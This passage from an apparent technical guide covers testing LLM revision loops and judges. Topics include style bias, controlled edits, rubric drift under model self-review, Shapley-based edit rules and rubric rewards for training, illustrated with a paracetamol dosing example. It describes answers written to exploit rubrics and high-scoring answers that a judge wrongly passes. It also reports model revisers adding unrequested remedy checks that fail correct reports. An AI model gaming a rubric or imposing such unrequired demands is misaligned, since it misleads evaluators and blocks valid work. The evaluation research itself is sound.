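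A blind judge still needs the source material that the answer should rest on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses "blind" differently, for a judge that sees the question and the answer but not this material. When a system used such a judge's advice to revise its answers to questions from HaluEval, a test for invented facts, its result fell by 0.037. The control fell by 0.030, so the advice did no measurable good.

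The separate check for facts and omissions can find what the rubric forgot, such as the lower paracetamol dose for people under 50 kg.

Thirty questions are enough for the human comparison to detect a strong preference. If the two drafts were equally good, people would choose the last one about 15 times, and a split of 21 to 9 or wider would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 20 to 10 is weaker evidence, because a split at least that wide would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

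### What polishing alone can do

In the wording-only control, the reviser must keep every fact, figure, condition and recommendation. The judge, the rubric and the number of rounds stay the same.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran something close to this control. GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of machine learning papers ten times, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve all technical content. Gemini 3.5 Flash then rated three versions of ten abstracts from 1 to 5:

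| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The equally weighted average of the four criteria rises from 4.1 to 5.0 while the content stays the same. Some of that gain is probably real, since an abstract can become clearer. But Gemini saw the three versions together, which may have exaggerated the differences. Under the settings used for these abstracts, the text stopped changing after two or three revisions on average, yet the conciseness score rose by 0.8 points between the first revision and the tenth.

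### An invented example

Suppose the test produces these results on a 5-point scale. The numbers are invented:

| Drafts and judge | Average rise from first to last draft |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, scores given in the loop | 1.2 |
| Ordinary loop, blind judge | 0.7 |
| Wording-only control, blind judge | 0.5 |
| Difference between the two blind results | 0.2 |

The original 1.2-point gain shrinks by 0.5 points when the judge no longer sees the history. Polishing alone can produce another 0.5 points, which leaves about 0.2 points that may reflect better substance.

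The remainder is small enough to be noise. Both versions of the loop start from the same first drafts, so those scores cancel out, and the 0.2 is simply the average difference between two sets of final drafts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 across questions, the margin of error with 100 questions is

1.96 × 0.8 / √100 ≈ 0.16

and the gain probably lies between 0.04 and 0.36. With 40 questions, the margin would be 0.25, and the loop might have improved nothing but the wording.

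### When the subtraction fails

Subtracting the control assumes that the effects of wording and content add up. Let V(c, w) be the average blind score, where c and w are 0 for the original content and wording and 1 for the revised ones. The ordinary loop measures V(1, 1) − V(0, 0), and the control measures V(0, 1) − V(0, 0). Their difference is

V(1, 1) − V(0, 1)

which is the value of the new content in an answer that is already polished. It equals the value of the same content in the original wording, V(1, 0) − V(0, 0), only if the effects add.

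The effects of new wording and new content don't simply add together near the top of the scale. Suppose first drafts average 4.2 out of 5, new wording alone would raise them to 4.7, and new content alone would raise them to 4.8. Both together can't raise the average above 5, so subtracting the wording-only score credits the content with at most 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3 points, half of the 0.6 it adds alone. The effects can also depend on each other lower on the scale, for instance if a judge overlooks a new warning until a heading draws attention to it.

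The calculation also assumes that the control polishes the answers as much as the ordinary loop does. A reviser allowed to change only the wording might polish more, in which case the calculation would subtract too much.

A fourth set of drafts can test whether the effects add. The developer inserts the new facts from the last draft into the first draft and changes nothing else. If the effects add, these content-only drafts should gain about 0.2 points in the invented example. If they gain 0.6, the effects overlap, and 0.2 understates the improvement. Even a clear gain could come from a confident false statement that the judge accepted, so it counts as an improvement only if the facts pass the check against the source.

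### Measuring a judge's response to style and substance

The draft comparison relies on a judge that can recognize better substance. If the judge can't, the control and the ordinary loop will get similar scores even when the loop has corrected serious errors.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested this ability with 600 research ideas taken from conference papers. A model rewrote each idea in several styles, such as wordy, overconfident or visionary. It also produced versions with different substance: one enriched with useful detail, one hollowed out and one with a logical flaw. Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. The researchers calculated three measures:

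- The Style Bias Index is the average size of the score change when only style changes. For each idea and criterion, it takes |score of the restyled version − score of a neutral paraphrase|. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score.
- The Adversarial Win Rate covers pairs in which style and substance conflict. It is the share in which a plainly written strong idea beats a weak one in impressive packaging.

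These are the results when the judges had no background literature:

| Judge | Score change from style alone | Better substance recognized | Substance beats style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| AI-Scientist, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 45% | 72% |
| OpenReviewer, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 16% | 61% |
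| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

A developer who looked only at the first measure would choose Qwen3.5-27B, which identified the answer with better substance in about half the pairs. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B was more affected by style but identified the answer with better substance far more often. The published error margins are consistent with each percentage being based on about 100 pairs, so gaps of about ten points could be due to chance, but the two models' gap on substance is much larger.

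A judge that gives every idea a 3 gets a perfect score of 0 on the first measure, the Style Bias Index. It fails completely on the other two measures, which count a tie as a failure to recognize substance. OpenReviewer came close to this when it also received a fixed set of papers from the field. Its Style Bias Index fell to 0.08, and both of its other results fell to 0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed in the same direction, though less, when it received papers related to each idea. Its Style Bias Index fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but it now recognized better substance in only 40% of pairs.

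Scores can legitimately change with style. Clarity scores changed the most, by an average of 1.19 points, and a wordy version may really be less clear. For a revision loop, it makes more sense to calculate the measure separately for correctness, completeness and safety. Because the measure uses absolute values, random variation in a judge's scores can also look like style bias, so the developer should compare the result with the average absolute change when the judge scores the same text twice.

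Telling the judges to consider the influence of style raised their recognition of better substance only from 50% to 55%, averaged over the four general-purpose judges and three background settings. A small model trained to identify each text's style and warn the judge about it raised the figure to 76%. None of the judges was a leading commercial model, so a developer using such a model would need to test it rather than assume similar results.

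### Controlled edits

The developer can run a simpler version of this test on the loop's own answers by changing one detail at a time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such edits with the criterion of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only register, word order or format, and it should change when an edit makes the claim broader or more certain. Three people sorted the edits into these two groups, because a model might share the judge's blind spots.

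The researchers measured two rates:

- Invariance S is the share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity R is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. To compare judges fairly, the researchers asked each for a graded score and set the cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. Seven judges then averaged 0.945 for S but only 0.319 for R. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

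The judges noticed some kinds of edit more often than others. The last column gives invented parallels from the dose question:

| Edit | Noticed | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% | "Some cold remedies contain paracetamol" becomes "All cold remedies contain paracetamol" |
| Condition removed | 37.9% | "Adults over 50 kg can take two tablets" becomes "Adults can take two tablets" |
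| Wider population | 29.9% | "Adults can take two tablets" becomes "Anyone can take two tablets" |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% | "This relieves headaches" becomes "This reliably relieves headaches" |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% | "You may need a lower dose" becomes "You need a lower dose" |

Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and judging whether a claim fits its evidence is harder than checking a number. A judge might also notice a change but consider it too small to alter the verdict. The low rates are still a concern for revision loops, because removing conditions and hedges is a common way to shorten text. For example, removing a weight condition from a dosage instruction might leave "Adults can take two tablets", which is shorter and reads better but is wrong for someone who weighs 45 kg.

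Making two neutral and two meaningful edits to each of 20 good answers to the dose question would give 40 tests of each rate. People have to decide in advance whether some edits should make the check fail, such as changing "don't combine them" to "try not to combine them", which softens a safety warning.

Chen and colleagues also found a problem with the wording-only control. Their model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a claim about the evidence. Annotators found that the claim had changed in 67% of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences. Better instructions didn't stop this, but a program that rejected a list of such phrases cut the share to 11%. In the study of research ideas, human annotators found that about 7% of the style-only rewrites had altered the substance. Before trusting the control, a developer should have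 someone compare a sample of its first and last drafts for added, lost or strengthened claims.

### Checking the answers that pass

A judge can also apply a criterion exactly as written and still pass an answer that defeats its purpose. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audited rubrics for this weakness in *PReMISE*. One model wrote answers meant to score high on a criterion without serving its purpose, and a judge scored them. A separate verifier, which didn't see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring answers served that purpose.

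With the original rubrics, 46.4% of the attempts received a high score but failed verification. That share fell to 36.0% after the researchers rewrote the criteria. Agreement between judges hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several raters, went from 0.531 to 0.519.

High agreement gives little protection against answers written to exploit the rubric. On one dataset, rubrics from two generation methods had almost the same alpha, 0.805 and 0.811, but these answers succeeded 69% of the time with one method and 30% with the other. The rates should be lower for ordinary drafts. The verifier also made mistakes, and a majority of human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of its flags.

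A loop already produces high-scoring answers, so the developer doesn't have to create any. Someone who hasn't seen the scores can read about 30 final drafts that passed and judge whether each one serves the purpose of the required criteria. For example, the criterion about other products with paracetamol is meant to keep readers from taking a double dose. An answer might pass by mentioning cold remedies but leave the reader unaware that they count toward the daily limit. Even if all 30 drafts are fine, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

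### When to stop

These tests suggest three reasons to stop revising:

- Only style moves. If the scores for correctness, completeness and safety stay the same for two rounds while style rises, another round will probably bring more polish and little else.
- Blind scores flatten. The developer can see this in the test by plotting the average blind score for each round, then setting the maximum number of revisions where the curve levels off.
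- A required criterion falls. If a revision drops the warning about cold remedies, the loop should go back to the last draft that included it.

If a required check still fails when the loop stops, a person should look at the answer, because stopping doesn't mean the answer is good enough to deliver.

The blind scores work better for setting a general limit than for deciding when to stop on a single answer. On one answer, the judge's run-to-run variation can easily hide a real improvement of 0.2 points. Averaging over 100 questions reduces that variation to a tenth of its size.

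Some systems also measure how much the text changes. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping after two revisions in a row that each change less than 2% of the characters and change the word count by less than 3%. With GPT-5.5's default settings, the abstracts met this condition after 2.4 revisions on average. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, stops when successive drafts are very similar and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. It requires both signals because random variation in either one could end the loop too early. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) also proposes stopping when the text has stopped changing and its quality score has stopped rising.

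Small edits are a reasonable sign that further revision will change little, but edit size doesn't measure safety. Changing "four hours" to "two hours" in the revised paracetamol answer alters about 1.5% of the characters and leaves the word count the same. The required checks therefore have to run on every draft, however small the change.

Revising an answer too many times can make it worse than the first draft. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice growers from one farm's data and revise it ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions in random order. The average score rose by about a third, peaked at the third or fourth revision, then fell below the first version's. The conciseness score fell from the start, while the score for considering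 costs rose even though the model had no economic data. The study tested only one series of drafts, so it doesn't show that three or four revisions is a general limit.

Fourteen model judges scored the same versions 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did, but they ranked the rounds in a similar order. Such judges are of little use for deciding whether advice is good enough, but some can show when it has stopped improving. The best judge placed the peak score within one round of where the scientists placed it in 87.5% of the score series. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so in 12.5%.

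## Revising the rubric without moving its standard

People who check finished answers against the source often find something the rubric left out, such as the lower paracetamol dose for people under 50 kg. The developer then has to revise the rubric, and any change to its text can also move the standard it sets.

### Why criteria change during grading

It's hard to write a complete rubric before reading any answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers write checks for a task in which GPT-3.5 picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and had the developers mark answers as good or bad. It then chose the version of each check that agreed best with those marks.

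The developers' criteria changed as they read answers, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed every answer that listed anything other than a proper noun, but after more reading they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One developer gave some answers bad marks just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

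The same thing could easily happen with the dose question. An answer might give the limit as "no more than 4 g in 24 hours", which is correct but leaves the reader to work out that it means eight tablets. The developer may not consider whether such an answer should pass until they see one.

The sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on the answers the developers happened to see, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of answers.

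A person's change of mind is a good reason to revise a rubric. Rubric drift becomes a problem when an edit moves the standard without anyone deciding to, which can happen when a developer asks a model to tidy up the rubric.

### Four rounds of self-review

Asgari and colleagues tested this with their security reports. They gave a Claude model the rubrics for all 12 systems and asked it to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. The model revised the rubrics four times without seeing any labelled reports during the review. Sonnet 5.5 then graded 36 correct and 72 flawed reports with the revised rubrics.

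The experiment started from two rubrics described earlier, the hand-written one and a label-taught one. The label-taught rubric, which Opus had revised using labelled reports, included the open check on other weaknesses. The omissions in the table are the 12 unplanned ones, where a report left out the extra weakness added to the inventory.

| Reviser | Hand-written start: correct passed | Hand-written start: omissions caught | Label-taught start: correct passed | Label-taught start: omissions caught |
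|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 92% | 78% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 33% | 67% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Opus, number of checks fixed | 72% | 25% | 81% | 17% |
| Opus, deleting and merging only | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The revisers mainly added demands to the hand-written rubric. The task was only to report problems, but at the start one check across the 12 systems required the report to recommend a remedy. After four rounds, Opus's rubrics had 13 such checks, Haiku's had 12 and Sonnet's had 11. In the first Opus run, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen to 6% after two rounds.

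For the storage system with the exposed payroll files, three of Opus's final checks each failed all three correct reports. The checks required advice on closing off the files, a mention of missing logs on a second account, and a mention of at least one minor gap, such as missing resource locks. The report with the unplanned omission failed the same three checks. The rubric caught that omission only because it failed every report, so the 92% in the table is not evidence of better coverage.

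The label-taught rubric became more lenient about omissions. Opus deleted the open check for nearly every system, describing it in one of its change notes as "the vague completeness check". For the storage system, the check's example was an extra credential or key weakness, and Opus objected that no such weakness existed. Opus's inventory contained none, but Asgari and colleagues graded some reports against a longer inventory, in which one account's keys hadn't been changed for 400 days.

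Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of the items it expected, so the check no longer covered anything else. Haiku wrote the answer into several checks, stating that the inventory contained no further weakness. In all these runs, the rubrics still caught the other 60 flawed reports, so a test set without unplanned omissions would have shown no loss of coverage.

The open check proposed earlier for the dose question, that the answer covers every applicable NHS limit, has the same weakness. A model might flag it as vague and replace it with a check for the single dose, the gap between doses and the daily maximum. The new check would be easier to apply, but it would pass an answer that omits the lower dose for people under 50 kg.

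Keeping the number of checks fixed didn't prevent drift, because the model could still rewrite each one. Allowing Opus only to delete or merge checks did prevent it on these reports. The hand-written rubric shrank from 6.0 to 4.0 checks per system and the label-taught one from 7.9 to 5.8, and neither got worse. But deleting or merging checks can't add a missing one, and the hand-written rubric still caught none of the unplanned omissions.

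There were only 12 unplanned omissions, so each report changes the rate by about eight percentage points, and Haiku's fall from 100% to 67% could be chance. The falls from 97% to 6% and from 100% to 8% are far too large to be chance.

### The same drift with human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on SummEdits and RAGTruth, where people had labelled the summaries and answers. Opus first revised its own general checks using some of the labelled examples, then reviewed the result for two rounds without labels. Each cell gives correct passed, then flawed caught, on other examples:

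| Rubric | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus | 72.5% / 79.6% | 42.9% / 91.1% |
| Revised with human labels | 78.4% / 81.6% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
| Then free self-review | 58.8% / 85.7% | 48.2% / 94.6% |
| Then self-review, number of checks fixed | 60.8% / 85.7% | 51.8% / 92.9% |
| Then deleting and merging only | 70.6% / 85.7% | 69.6% / 87.5% |

Free self-review caught a few more flawed texts but rejected many more good ones, so balanced accuracy fell from about 80% to about 72% on both datasets.

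The change notes help explain the fall. Opus had learned from the RAGTruth labels that the annotators forgave slips in minor details, such as a slightly miscounted winning streak, and had written this exemption into a check. In the first round of self-review, it removed the exemption and added a check requiring every copied detail to be accurate, however minor. On SummEdits, Opus explained that it had tightened clauses "a literal judge could exploit", although those clauses were there because of the human labels.

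Deleting and merging checks was again the mildest form of revision, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of correct summaries that passed by eight percentage points. Some merged checks were longer and combined more requirements. The drop amounts to four summaries out of 51, so it could be chance.

### Why the model's own tests missed the fault

A model can write tests for a rubric to guard against bad edits, as software developers do for code. Asgari and colleagues tried this on the model-written security rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote 72 test reports and stated which should pass. A judge graded them, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge disagreed with it.

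In every round, the judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of the 72 test reports, but after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The test reports that were supposed to pass contained the remedies that the rubric required, so the tests and the rubric contained the same mistake. If a model wrongly treats an explanation of liver damage as necessary in a good answer about dosage, it will write test answers that include one, and they will all pass.

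The fault became clear when Opus received 36 reports from four of the systems, each labelled only "pass" or "fail". The judge's verdict and its answers to the separate checks appeared next to each label, with disagreements flagged. One correct storage report, for instance, had failed three checks because it didn't mention a second account's logs or missing resource locks and gave no advice on closing off the files. Its "pass" label showed that none of these was required.

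A single revision raised the share of correct reports that the rubric passed from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the rubric still caught every flawed report it had caught before. Part of the 83.3% comes from reports on four systems that Opus had already seen with their labels. On the other eight systems, the revised rubric passed 75% of correct reports, compared with 95.8% for the hand-written rubric, so the lesson from the four systems carried over only partly.

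### Measuring what each check contributes

Before deleting a check, a developer needs to know what the rubric would lose. Counting how many answers a check fails can mislead, because several checks may fail the same flawed answer. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility for failed answers among the checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it.

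Let F be the set of checks that failed an answer. If every check must pass, a smaller rubric made up of the checks in S would give the result

v(S) = 1 (fail) if S contains at least one check from F, and 0 (pass) otherwise

Now build the rubric by adding its checks in random order. The answer passes until the first check from F arrives, and later checks from F change nothing. A check's Shapley value is its average effect on the result over all possible orders. Since each check in F is equally likely to come first,

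share of a check = 1 / (number of checks that failed the answer)

A check that passed the answer has a share of 0. The share counts as credit if the answer is flawed and as blame if the answer is correct. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one to fail a flawed answer.

Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with four checks and five answers. In the version below, the checks come from the dose question:

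- A: gives the 24-hour maximum
- B: warns about other products with paracetamol
- C: names a place to get help
- D: explains how an overdose damages the liver

| Answer | Human label | Checks that failed it | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| 4 | Correct | D | 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | – |

Adding up the shares gives:

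| Check | Credit | Blame | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed answers caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of correct answers failed. Without check A, flawed answer 1 would pass, so A has to stay. Deleting check D would let correct answer 4 pass without letting any flawed answer through, because B and C would still fail answer 3.

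Deleting either B or C alone changes no verdict. Deleting both leaves D as the only check that fails answer 3, so deleting D as well would let that answer pass. The developer therefore has to recalculate the shares after every accepted edit. A check with zero credit may still be useful. For example, a check for the lower dose would have no credit if every labelled answer happened to mention that dose.

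The calculation reuses the judge's existing answers, so it requires no new calls. It assumes that the judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on the other checks in the prompt. In the security task, moving a check into a longer or shorter list changed 2.1 to 3.5% of answers, about as much as running the same list twice. If a judge's answers depended more on the other checks, the developer would have to rerun the judge with the shortened rubric.

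Asgari and colleagues applied these measures to the 186 checks that disappeared during self-review of the security rubrics. They found that 78 had a unique catch and only two had any blame. These figures make the deletions look worse than they were, because a program matched old checks to new ones by text similarity. A heavily rewritten check therefore counted as one deletion and one addition, though the new version may have caught the same reports. Still, the low blame figure shows that the revisers weren't removing the checks that caused false failures.

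### Four rules for accepting edits

Asgari and colleagues then tested four rules for deciding which of a model's edits to accept:

| Rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Regression test | The whole revision, if correct passed or flawed caught falls by two or more labelled reports, or if the rubric stops catching an unplanned omission |
| Freeze | Deleting or rewriting any check that came from a person or from labels, and adding any check that fails more than half of a system's reports |
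| Shapley rule | Deleting a check with a unique catch, adding a check with blame, and any rewrite that fails another correct report or loses a unique catch |
| Combined rule | Everything that the freeze or the Shapley rule blocks |

They applied the rules to the ten series of revisions in which the model could do more than delete and merge, and scored the results on eight systems. The regression test used labels from the other four systems.

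The regression test rejected every revision in nine of the ten series, but it wrongly accepted Sonnet's revision of the hand-written rubric. A regression test can catch only damage that shows up in its own examples, and this revision changed no verdicts on the four labelled systems. On the other eight systems, the share of correct outputs that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%.

The freeze can be applied to a model's proposed edits without labels. It preserved the open check, and the label-taught rubrics still caught every unplanned omission. But it allowed new checks that failed only a minority of reports, and the share of correct reports that passed fell to 83.3% under Haiku's revision of the hand-written rubric.

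With the Shapley rule, rubrics that started from the hand-written one passed 83.3% to 100% of correct reports, but the rule did not protect the open check. To keep the test fair, Asgari and colleagues set aside each report's own label when choosing the edits to accept before grading that report. Each system had only one unplanned omission, so without that label the open check seemed to catch nothing that the other checks missed, and the rule allowed its deletion. The share of omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50%. The researchers recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw.

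The combined rule did best. Starting from the hand-written rubric, it kept the share of correct reports that passed between 91.7% and 95.8%. Starting from the label-taught rubric, it still caught every unplanned omission. The exception was Sonnet's revision of the label-taught rubric, where the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58.3%. Sonnet had reworded the open check so heavily that the matching program classified it as new, and the freeze doesn't cover new checks. The reworded check wrongly failed one correct report per system, and the Shapley rule missed the mistake because that report's label was ignored.

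On RAGTruth, the combined rule kept the share of correct outputs that passed at 71.4% after free self-review, but on SummEdits it recovered only half of the loss, raising the share from 58.8% to 68.6%. Some of what was learned from the SummEdits labels was in single clauses of otherwise unchanged checks, and the freeze covered only 7 of the 11 checks.

Refusing every edit would also have kept the rubrics at their starting quality. Only one series that started from the hand-written rubric has published figures on unplanned omissions, and in it the rubric still caught none of them after four rounds of revision under the combined rule. The freeze keeps every old check, so the rubric can also fill up with near-duplicates. The storage system's rubric grew from 6 checks to 12.

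One series did improve. On RAGTruth, with the number of checks fixed, the Shapley rule alone raised the share of correct responses passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and the share of flawed responses caught from 89.3% to 92.9%. The combined rule blocked those rewrites. This is a single result on 112 responses, but it suggests that a freeze meant to protect good checks also blocks some rewrites that would improve them.

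In these experiments, all the judges and revisers were Claude models, as were the models that wrote rubrics. The combined rule gave similar results with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as judges, but that doesn't show what would happen with another company's models. Their revisions might drift less, or drift toward something other than advice on remedies.

### Revision tied to outside evidence

Self-review went wrong when the model relied only on its own idea of a good report. Other projects give the reviser evidence from people, other models or test results.

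*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns a rubric from the comments reviewers leave in the margins of drafts. A model first writes a rubric from past comments. It then uses the rubric to predict what a reviewer wrote about a passage, compares the prediction with the real comment, and revises the criteria it relied on. After ten rounds, the version that best predicts a separate set of comments becomes the final rubric.

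On new drafts, another model rated the match between predicted and actual comments from 0 to 10. The average over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Yoshida and colleagues also had a model revise weak drafts for three rounds and counted how many more criteria from an expert rubric each draft met:

| Rubric used for revision | Additional expert criteria met |
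|---|---|
| None | 3.41 |
| First rubric | 4.03 |
| Refined rubric | 4.30 |

Having a rubric helped more than refining it. Refinement raised coverage of the experts' criteria by 1.17 points on a 10-point scale, but it also added some excessive or inappropriate criteria, which lowered precision by 0.19 points. Only two of the nine tasks used comments by real reviewers. On those, refinement raised the prediction score by about 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs of the first rubric, so the evidence that refinement helps with real comments is still weak.

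*Rubricon*, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, needs no human labels. In each round, a model writes an answer intended to satisfy the whole rubric. A separate reviewer, given only the task and the answer, lists what is missing. The model turns these omissions into criteria and adds others for defects found in deliberately bad answers. Rubricon then removes the criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's.

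To test the rubrics, the researchers ranked eight models' answers with them and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average correlation rose in stages:

| Stage | Correlation with expert rankings | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Best first draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | – |

The best rival method reached 0.393. These gains seem to conflict with the security experiment, where a model also added whatever it thought was missing. The way the scores are used may explain much of the difference. Rubricon's scores are weighted sums, so a needless criterion lowers an answer's score by a few points, while in the security task it made the whole report fail. Ranking the answers also can't expose a criterion that they all fail, because that criterion lowers every score equally. And if strong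 models give unrequested advice more often than weak ones, the pruning would not remove a criterion that requires such advice. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit a rubric that guides its own training. After a round of training, the model reads its results on several benchmarks, looks for recurring failures that the rubric doesn't cover, and proposes edits. A fixed program accepts an edit only if the edit is small, cites evidence and keeps certain core wording. The program accepted a stricter clause on factual claims, which allowed common knowledge only if the answer gave a source. It rejected a rewrite of the verification clause because part of the core wording was missing.

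To measure the edit's effect, the researchers continued training the same model with the old rubric and with the new one:

| Benchmark | Before | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MATH-Hard | 64.18 | 63.82 | 63.72 |
| MT-Bench | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| WildBench | 3.727 | 3.781 | 3.836 |

The BBH score rose by almost three points with the new rubric, but the comparison shows that it rose slightly more with the old one. The edit clearly helped only on MT-Bench, where it recovered most of a decline. Some of the feedback that prompted the edit also came from questions used in the final test. So the experiment gives little reason to think that this edit improved the rubric, although the program limited how far a single edit could change it.

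People can also help by deciding which criteria matter, without supplying new examples. Shankar and colleagues tested this on product descriptions, comparing EvalGen, where a person approved the criteria, with a fully automatic method. Both wrongly failed 39% of good descriptions, but EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, while the automatic method caught 49% with nine. On a second task, extracting facts from medical conversations, both caught 33% of bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and the automatic method used five.

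### Freezing the whole rubric or judging each edit

A developer can also avoid rubric drift by forbidding edits. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* with a system called Rulers. A model converts a human-written rubric into a checklist once, with definitions of the score levels and rules for what counts as evidence. The software then stores a hash, a short code calculated from the checklist that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The judge uses the same checklist for every answer and has to cite evidence from the answer. Finally, the system uses 200 human-scored examples to calibrate the scores.

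The fixed checklist is meant to stop the judge from reinterpreting a broad rubric each time it grades. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade from the original rubric instead, its agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 in weighted kappa. Given the margins of error, any one of these falls could be due to chance. Removing the final calibration step lowered agreement at least as much.

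Freezing a rubric preserves its faults. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague or incomplete source rubric may lead to an equally vague or incomplete checklist. The hand-written security rubric would have kept missing every unplanned omission if it had been frozen. Judging edits one by one allows repairs, but it requires labelled answers, and an edit that passes on those answers can still do harm on other answers. Asgari and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which edits that passed standard validation still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the domains of interest.

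The rubric has to stay fixed during a run of a self-evaluation loop, so revisions belong between runs. A model can suggest edits then, but a person should approve any that add or tighten a requirement. Saving the rubric's hash with every score shows which version was used.

A developer can measure the effect of an edit by scoring the anchor set with both the old and new rubrics. Suppose 40 of 60 anchor answers pass the old rubric, and only 9 of those 40 mention the lower dose for people under 50 kg. After the developer adds a check for that dose, the same judge passes only 9 of the 60. The pass rate falls from 67% to 15% although no answer has changed. Anyone comparing the loop's results before and after the edit needs both figures, or the answers will seem to have become much worse.

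In this example, people labelled the other 31 answers correct without considering the lower dose. With those labels, the new check would seem to fail 31 good answers, so both the regression test and the Shapley rule would block it. If the developer has decided that a good answer must mention the lower dose, someone has to relabel the anchors by that standard before changing the rubric.

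## Training a model on rubric scores

A revision loop uses rubric scores to change one answer, while reinforcement learning uses them to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to every prompt. The model answers a question several times, a judge gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

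Errors in the rubric or the judge do more damage in training than in a revision loop. If a judge wrongly passes a paracetamol answer that lacks the warning about cold remedies, a revision loop delivers one incomplete answer, but training on that verdict can teach the model to leave out such warnings in general. Training also produces many thousands of answers, so some are likely to exploit a loophole that a few revisions would probably miss, and rewarding those answers makes them common. If the model is its own judge, every update also changes the judge.

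### From checks to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. For each training question, a model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 checks and labels each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. Each check scores 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it fails, and the reward is the weighted mean of these scores.

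The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented group, answer 3 gives the daily maximum as twelve tablets, and answer 4 is the first paracetamol draft:

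| Check and weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
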